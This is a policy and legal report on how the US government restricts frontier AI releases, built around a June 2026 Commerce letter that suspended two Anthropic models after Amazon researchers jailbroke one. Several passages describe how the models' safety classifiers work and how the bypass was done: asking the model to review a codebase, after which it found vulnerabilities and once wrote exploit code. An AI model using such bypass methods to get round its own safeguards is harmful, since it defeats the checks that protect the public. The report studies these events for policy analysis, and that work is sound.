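# General rules or company-specific notices: how governments control the release of frontier AI models

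## Rules, orders and informal requests as ways to control an AI model's release

Governments that want to restrict the release of a powerful AI model can publish a rule for every developer or send a private notice to one. The United States sent such a notice on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

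### What releasing a frontier model means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers can release a model, meaning make it available to people outside the company, in two ways. The first is remote access, where the model stays on the developer's servers. A user types a request into an app, or a customer's program sends one through an application programming interface (API), and the servers run the model and return only the answer. The second is to hand over the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy.

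A developer can end remote access within hours but cannot recall weights that others have already copied, so a restriction on handing over weights achieves very little unless it arrives before the release. Anthropic offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by remote access only, which is why a letter could still take them off the market after launch. US export law uses "release" more narrowly, to mean disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. Lawyers disagree about whether a developer does that when its servers answer a question from abroad.

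### Why officials might want to stop one

In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian technology, proposed to collect safety test results from developers. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) covers tests of whether a model makes it easier for people outside any government to develop biological weapons, can find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, or could replicate itself, and whether people could use it to influence real or virtual events. BIS also wanted to know how well developers protected their models against theft by foreign adversaries.

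The concern in June 2026 was software vulnerabilities. Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). Anthropic said he gave no specifics, and inferred that someone had shown the government a jailbreak.

A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that check an answer while the model is producing it. Some jailbreaks work only in a narrow set of circumstances. Others are universal, which OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) defines as able to work across many prompts or contexts. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects that people will eventually find universal ones too. If that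 is right, testing before launch can't settle whether a model is safe to release. A model that looked acceptable may look dangerous days later because of something a tester found, and officials will then want an instrument that works in hours.

Governments also have a reason to hesitate before restricting a model, because a restriction takes a tool away from defenders as well as attackers. The skill that lets an attacker find a security flaw in software also lets the software's owner find and fix it first.

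### Export licences and who runs them

In June 2026 the United States had no licensing system specifically for frontier models, and Lutnick used export controls instead. When an export licence is required, the exporter must apply to BIS, stating what it wants to send and to whom, and may not send it until BIS agrees. Congress provided the authority for these controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and BIS writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Companies that break these rules risk civil and criminal penalties. The controls also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose, but many AI researchers at American companies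 are.

Officials designed this system for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that frontier models fit it awkwardly, because the model stays in the United States while people all over the world use it through the cloud. This mattered in June, when Anthropic formally faced a licence requirement for foreigners. The letter explained how to apply, but the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so everyone lost access, including Americans.

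### Four instruments on one scale

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how US agencies make rules and how courts review them. Most people use the word "rule" to mean a published legal requirement that applies to everyone who meets its terms. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a rule more broadly, as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect", which might include an instruction to a single firm. It defines an order as the final disposition of a matter. The everyday sense of "rule" is more useful for comparing ways to stop a release, and under it an agency has roughly four instruments, from the most formal and general to the least.

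| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can read it | Whom officials hear first | How soon it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule made by notice and comment | Everyone who meets its terms | Anyone | Anyone who sends a comment | Usually months after the proposal, at the least |
| Interim final rule | Everyone who meets its terms | Anyone | Other officials; the public comments afterwards | On publication, though the agency may allow time to comply |
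| Order or notice to one company | The named company | Often only the company | Whomever they choose to consult, unless a statute requires a hearing | Often on receipt |
| Informal request or guidance | Nobody, in law | Anyone, for published guidance; often only the company, for a request | Whomever they choose to consult | Never in law, though a company may comply at once |

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and answers them before a rule becomes binding. An example of the first stage is the BIS proposal of 11 September 2024, which would have required any company whose models met technical conditions set by the Commerce Department to report quarterly on its training runs, security and test results. Anyone could comment until 11 October, and a company could mark part of its comment as confidential. After answering the comments, an agency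 normally has to publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

Much of the delay came before the public saw a draft, which was more than ten months after President Biden ordered the reporting on 30 October 2023. While it was still preparing the general rule, BIS collected a first round of the same information through a mandatory survey, which it sent in January 2024 to the companies it had identified as likely developers.

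Agencies can sometimes make rules without notice and comment. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions (National Archives). An agency can also skip the procedure if it finds "good cause" to think that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

An agency makes an interim final rule binding first and takes comments later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used one in January 2025 for the AI Diffusion Rule, which, among other things, imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the weights of certain advanced models. The law firm King & Spalding gives the threshold as more than 10^26 computational operations in training, for models whose weights the developer keeps private. An interim final rule can still allow time for compliance. BIS's *Public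 Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply, and a full year for a few provisions.

In November 2026, BIS used the same instrument, an interim final rule, to control remote access to advanced chips. The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, and the public can comment only afterwards, until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Other parts of government were involved earlier. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Although the rule is general, it also lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single party by informing it of a risk, as the National Law Review's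 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

The June letter belongs to the third row. Export lawyers call it an "is informed" letter because Commerce uses it to inform one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. According to Bloomberg reporters who saw a copy, Lutnick imposed the requirement "until further notice" and threatened penalties (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and bound the company immediately. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the measure and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The administration says officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Anthropic refused, so the company may have had some chance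 to make its case, though the procedure did not guarantee one.

Many agencies hold a hearing before they issue an order and publish it afterwards, whereas "is informed" letters are customarily kept private. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. A public restriction has often followed, so a letter to one company can serve as a trial version of a rule.

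The fourth instrument, an informal request, has no legal force but can still delay a launch. Two weeks after the June letter, OpenAI limited its new GPT‑5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. TechSpot (2026) traced the request to concerns in two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and said it was unclear what made a customer eligible. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default but thought cooperating was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. Anthropic's experience probably played some part in that decision, though OpenAI did not mention it.

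Such a request went further than the published policy. In Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the June letter, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

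Guidance, an agency's statement of how it reads the law or plans to act, also belongs in this row, but it can be public and can apply to a whole industry. BIS said in three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied widely on these opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent a letter that seems to be based on the opposite view.

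### Five tests for comparing them

*Speed* is how soon a developer must act after officials learn of a danger. A letter is very fast. How much this speed matters depends on how quickly the danger grows and whether stopping one model removes it.

*Quality of information* concerns what the deciding officials know, including facts that only the developer or outside testers hold. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon usable, while Anthropic said it had turned up a handful of minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and the names of the bodies that had prepared them. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo,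 they also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. Public comments can supply such missing facts, but they take time, and an agency cannot easily invite comment on classified evidence.

*Transparency* means that the people affected, other developers and the public can read the restriction, the reasons for it and its legal basis. Just Security observed that the government published none of these when it sent the June letter. General standards can be opaque too. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by measuring their cyber capabilities against a classified threshold. The same threshold applies to every developer, but developers cannot look it up.

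*Equal treatment* means that models with the same dangerous capability face the same restriction, whoever made them. The House members asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against one standard. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which made the choice of target look worse. A published rule treats models more equally, at least formally, but its threshold may be a poor measure of danger, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do and in how well their developers guard them.

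*The chance of correction* is the likelihood that someone will change or lift a mistaken or outdated restriction. Any interested person may petition an agency to amend or repeal a rule, and companies can challenge both rules and letters in court. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued over the June letter. The House members wanted to know who could restore access, by what criteria and by when.

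The record so far is mixed on whether rules do better than letters on this last test. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had issued four months earlier, but the licence requirement for model weights remained in the regulations until November 2026. The June letter lasted 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026) quotes Lutnick's stated ground for withdrawing it, a BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would now reach the wrong users. The withdrawal was quick, but it depended on the department that had imposed the restriction being willing to reconsider it.

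## The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic shared its first Mythos model in April 2026 with a small group of companies, warning that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for a wider release. These companies belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme whose members used Mythos to find and patch flaws in their own software. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Glasswing started with 12 American technology and financial firms and then grew in consultation with US security agencies.

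The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the June letter, apparently over this company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said it cut off the telecoms firm without any such threat. The National Security Agency was also pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. So some officials were already considering export controls when they heard about the jailbreak.

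On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Mythos 5 is newer than the April model, though some articles treat them as the same.

The most important safeguards here are classifiers, smaller AI systems that filter both requests and answers. When one blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one would be less likely to get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff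 spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### From Amazon's finding to the letter

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power. In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers were testing Fable 5 and found a way to prompt it past its safeguards. They told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to be on a call with White House officials about something else and mentioned the finding. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. (The Financial Times,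 in a piece republished as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), dates Jassy's conversation with officials to Friday.)

On Friday 12 June officials telephoned Anthropic and demanded that it fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. According to a source close to the company cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the first call gave no details and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Some later accounts say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter. That is probably a mistake, since the licence requirement took effect immediately and Herrera and Nolan place the deadline before that requirement.

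The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was reachable. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat. The source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

### What Lutnick ordered, and why everyone lost access

In the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Lutnick told Amodei to apply for an "individually-validated license", which officials grant case by case, before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered anyone using the models from abroad, foreign engineers working in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that keeping foreign staff away from a model might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

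Reporters who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times says that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), presents the risk of diversion as his reason. A Mayer Brown note on Mondaq says Lutnick relied partly on a regulation that allows a licence requirement when that risk is unacceptable. Both accounts can be right, because he seems to have named the kind of risk the regulation requires without giving facts to show that it existed.

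Officials gave journalists other reasons. One told Axios that the jailbreak had prompted the letter, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute. A person familiar with the matter said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

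Each of these possible reasons called for a different remedy. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak or vet its partners more strictly, but it could do little to speed up the government's work on its own defences. The company therefore started negotiating without a public statement of what would get the restriction lifted.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so blocking connections from other countries would not have satisfied it. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" and allowed no time to build a system for checking. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

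### The officials' account

David Sacks, who now co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined, saying the bypass was not serious. The administration then imposed the controls reluctantly, according to Sacks, and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

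Sacks thought Anthropic was being inconsistent. The company had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and in his view a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. His post is a second-hand account, which he introduced as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government.

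Other officials complained mainly about Anthropic's attitude. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. According to several sources cited by Fox Business, the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of Executive Order 14409, which covers voluntary testing. Fox Business also reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that is accurate, the jailbreak was much broader than Anthropic has described.

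### Anthropic's account

Anthropic says the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. In its statement of 12 June, the company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government and had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order. It said the minor vulnerabilities the technique found were all previously known.

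On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, which the earlier statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had by then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models.

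Anthropic's explanation depends on the safety margin in its classifiers, which deliberately block many harmless requests. Someone can therefore get past them and still obtain only harmless help. Anthropic distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It considers Amazon's finding minor, describing it as routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked out of caution.

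More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June supporting Anthropic and asking the government to lift the restrictions. The number of signatories later passed 120, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

### Where the accounts conflict

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that what Amazon got out of Fable 5 gave attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique could have produced. A method that gets a model to find easy bugs might also get it to find hard ones, even if weaker models can find the easy ones too. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the seriousness of the jailbreak remains unresolved in public because Anthropic was testing its own product, Amazon declined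 to discuss what it had told officials, and the government published no technical evidence with its order.

The accounts of whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw may differ partly in wording. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company initially held that the flaw was not a real issue and that it would do nothing. The source close to Anthropic says the company did not refuse to resolve the problem. Both might be describing the same calls, in which Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that people could easily do the same with other models. An official who had just asked for the model to be taken down could easily interpret this argument as a refusal.

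Security experts told the Financial Times that a fix would take weeks of research and might not prevent new jailbreaks. If so, the demand to "fix it or withdraw it" within 90 minutes left withdrawal as the only option, and Anthropic did not withdraw the models until the letter came. I think this is the most important fact about the first call, whichever side described its tone more fairly.

The government's role before the launch is also in dispute. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department itself had tested the model and approved it days before the release. Officials have not explained how the reported approval fits with the letter. Executive Order 14409 gave them no power to approve or stop a release, so "approval" may have meant only that the testers raised no objection.

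Officials also did not explain why they restricted only Anthropic's models, even though Jassy had warned them about the whole industry and GPT-5.5 could reportedly do the same tasks. Sacks denied that the restrictions were connected to Anthropic's earlier fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial harder to believe by writing on X that events were proving the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out.

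### The talks and the letter of 26 June

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The next day they met officials at the Commerce Department, where Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined them. By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked, Herrera and Nolan report. According to press accounts they cite, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible. By Thursday 18 June there were reports of a more achievable deal, in which the two sides would develop a way to judge when a future jailbreak was dangerous.

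Anthropic also changed who represented it in the talks. Tom Brown, a co-founder and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role. People familiar with the talks said the change reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" without a licence. An annex listed the partners, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that they were more than 100 US companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change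 the list at any time.

He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes some sense if officials were worried mainly about who the users were. Commerce could check a list of organisations, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5. But about 200 firms had used Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June, so many partners were still waiting. Foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get access.

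### The terms of the settlement

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on Tuesday 30 June. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis of his letter, lists three commitments that he said Anthropic had made:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
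- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms are still not public, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach.

Anthropic published its own, longer list of promises the same day. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised to give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards, and to assign staff to work with the government's evaluators. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them, provide computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for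 the industry. It isn't clear how many of these promises Lutnick required and how many Anthropic volunteered. Some continue testing work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years.

The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though that is little evidence of how well it would block other techniques. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. The earlier version had the weakness that set off the dispute.

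Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They propose to score each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first point. In June, officials had no standard for when to act, so Anthropic could not hold them to one. With an agreed scale, the two sides could at least have debated the jailbreak's score.

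After the withdrawal, Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but the government remained involved in who could use Mythos 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad.

### What happened to users

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. It had recalled the model, which it described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", without warning customers. After the recall, requests failed for developers who had built Fable 5 into their products. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* advised them to switch to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6 and to keep a second supplier ready.

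Business customers had little protection in their contracts. The law firm Spencer Fane says an 18-day suspension is longer than the short outages for which suppliers typically give credits, but shorter than the long-term unavailability that might let a customer end the contract. The firm now advises customers to negotiate terms that specifically cover a shutdown ordered by the government, including a requirement that the supplier tell them about any threatened export control.

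The shutdown also affected defenders. Glasswing partners could not use Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and the European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, had to work out what the order meant for Europeans. Helen Toner, executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that export controls were poorly suited to the purpose because allies were supposed to be using such models for cyber defence at that time.

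Fable 5 has been slightly less useful for programmers since its return because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says it is still working to reduce these errors.

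## How "is informed" letters work and whether they reach AI models

The clauses that give "is informed" letters their name are in Part 744 of the EAR, and BIS lists nine of them in its introduction to that part. Most cover a single danger, such as missiles or chemical and biological weapons. Lutnick relied on the clause about foreign military intelligence, section 744.22(b), and on a provision of ECRA about new technologies. The military-intelligence controls date from BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, an interim final rule of January 2021.

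### How BIS imposes and lifts a requirement

BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the text of section 744.22, allows BIS to issue a letter only after it finds an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services of certain countries will use an item, or that someone will divert it to them. The text does not define "unacceptable" or set a standard of evidence. A letter can cover any item "subject to the EAR", which includes almost everything located in the United States, even if the item is not on the Commerce Department's list of sensitive products.

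Section 744.22 also has no rule about who signs, so Lutnick, as head of the whole department, broke no rule by signing the June letter himself. The neighbouring section, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, is stricter. It allows only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, to notify a company, and it requires a signed letter within two working days of any oral notice.

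A valid letter can be short. BIS must identify the exports that need a licence and connect them to the risk, but section 744.22 does not require it to describe its evidence, set an end date or explain what would satisfy BIS. The June requirement was to last until BIS revised or rescinded it in a later letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A letter takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and even goods already in transit must stop until BIS grants a licence.

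The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but, according to Kessler, need not sign off on a letter, S&P Global reports. By contrast, a committee drawn from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides whether BIS lists a foreign company as a military end user. BIS publishes the company's name, and the company can ask the committee in writing to remove it. Section 744.22 did not give Anthropic this formal route of appeal within the government.

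BIS chose to keep the requirement secret. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS inform companies individually, by amending the regulations in the Federal Register, or by publishing a separate notice there. BIS could therefore have published the same requirement, on the same legal ground, on the day it took effect. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

To get a licence, Anthropic had to apply through BIS's online portal, refer to Lutnick's letter, and supply everything it knew about military-intelligence uses or users of its models. It would probably have struggled to get one, because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 "with a presumption of denial". The realistic way out was another letter, and both the partial exemption of 26 June and the full withdrawal came that way. In the letter granting the exemption, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he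 had found the safeguards for certain partners appropriate, as Axios and Semafor reported.

A company that ignores a letter risks criminal and civil penalties. The U.S. Code makes it unlawful to violate any regulation or order under ECRA, attempt to violate one, or help someone else do so. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If every foreign customer's use of Fable 5 counted as a separate export, Anthropic could have committed very many violations in one evening.

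BIS also sends milder letters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) summarises BIS's July 2024 guidance for companies that receive them. A "supplier list" letter, for example, warns a company about a foreign party that is not on BIS's public lists. If the government had mainly been worried about the South Korean telecommunications company, the conventional response would have been a letter about that one customer.

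### The record in the chip trade

Most of what outsiders know about earlier letters comes from companies that had to tell their investors. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing on 31 August 2022 that the government had informed it five days earlier of a licence requirement for its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100. The requirement covered China (including Hong Kong) and Russia, and officials cited the risk of military use there as the reason. AMD said it had received a similar requirement for its MI250 chip. BIS released a general rule on 7 October, six weeks after the letter to Nvidia. Its controls on advanced chips took effect two weeks later and applied the same performance limits to every chip company.

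Nvidia had designed its H20 chip for China to stay within the published limits. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the chip there, citing the risk that buyers would use it in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. BIS published no general rule with the same limits in 2025 and instead relaxed its licensing. Nvidia said in July that officials had assured it of licences, and the first ones arrived in August.

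In May 2025 BIS wrote to the leading makers of chip-design software, which engineers need to lay out modern chips. Cadence received its letter on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May, and the letters required both companies to get licences for sales to China. BIS rescinded the letters on 2 July, while Washington and Beijing were carrying out a trade agreement, and no public rule replaced them.

Only the 2022 letters followed the pattern Just Security describes, in which a private letter comes before a public restriction. The timing of the 2025 withdrawals suggests that officials can also use a letter as a bargaining tool. They can drop a letter more easily than a rule because they have published no findings to revise. All the chip letters, though, concerned sales to particular countries of concern, and none stopped a company from selling its product to Canadians.

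### Military intelligence as the ground for a worldwide ban

Section 744.22(b) names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and a small group of other countries that includes Iran and North Korea. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the provision an odd choice for that reason.

The government can reasonably answer that the list of countries identifies whose intelligence services BIS may worry about, and that the clause covers those services "wherever located". The clause also covers diversion, in which an item goes first to an innocent-looking buyer and then to the real user. Diversion is unusually easy with a model that anyone can reach over the internet. An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, could open an account through a company in Canada or borrow one from a student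 in California, and Anthropic might never notice. A ban on customers in China and Russia would not block either route. The administration could also point to its suspicions about the South Korean telecommunications company.

In a note on Mondaq, Mayer Brown accepts part of this. The firm thinks the finding of an unacceptable risk has a factual basis in the public record, given the offensive capabilities that the press had reported. But it says there is no precedent for using that finding to require licences for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

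Critics can also point to the wording, which lets BIS require a licence only for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers". Lutnick named two products but covered all destinations and all foreign persons. If that is specific enough, it is hard to see what the word would exclude. A foreign intelligence service could find a use for almost any good American software and get it through a third country, so on the broadest reading BIS could stop worldwide sales of nearly any program by letter.

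It is also unclear what makes a risk unacceptable. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests. Under the first, the model must let an adversary do materially more than it could with other tools. Under the second, the model only needs to have a sensitive capability. Anthropic's results with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 are a strong defence under the first test but almost irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the case for the second test, because a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, and proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may come too late. He also points out that the second test is much easier to apply, so officials may come to use it without ever deciding to. Section 744.22 is compatible with either test, and Lutnick did not say which he had used.

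The exemption of 26 June weakens the argument that only a total ban would have been adequate. Officials could perhaps have begun with a list of approved organisations on 12 June, at least for Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic already selected by hand. If giving someone access to a model counts as an export, section 744.22(b) probably gives Commerce a sound basis for some restriction on who receives these models, but the worldwide scope is much harder to defend.

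### Interim controls under the 2018 statute

Lutnick's other ground, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), appears broader because it has no list of countries. Congress wrote section 4817 to cover "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls might miss. The section has two stages. In the first, under subsection (a), the president sets up a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify such technologies. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. The process must also "include a notice and comment period".

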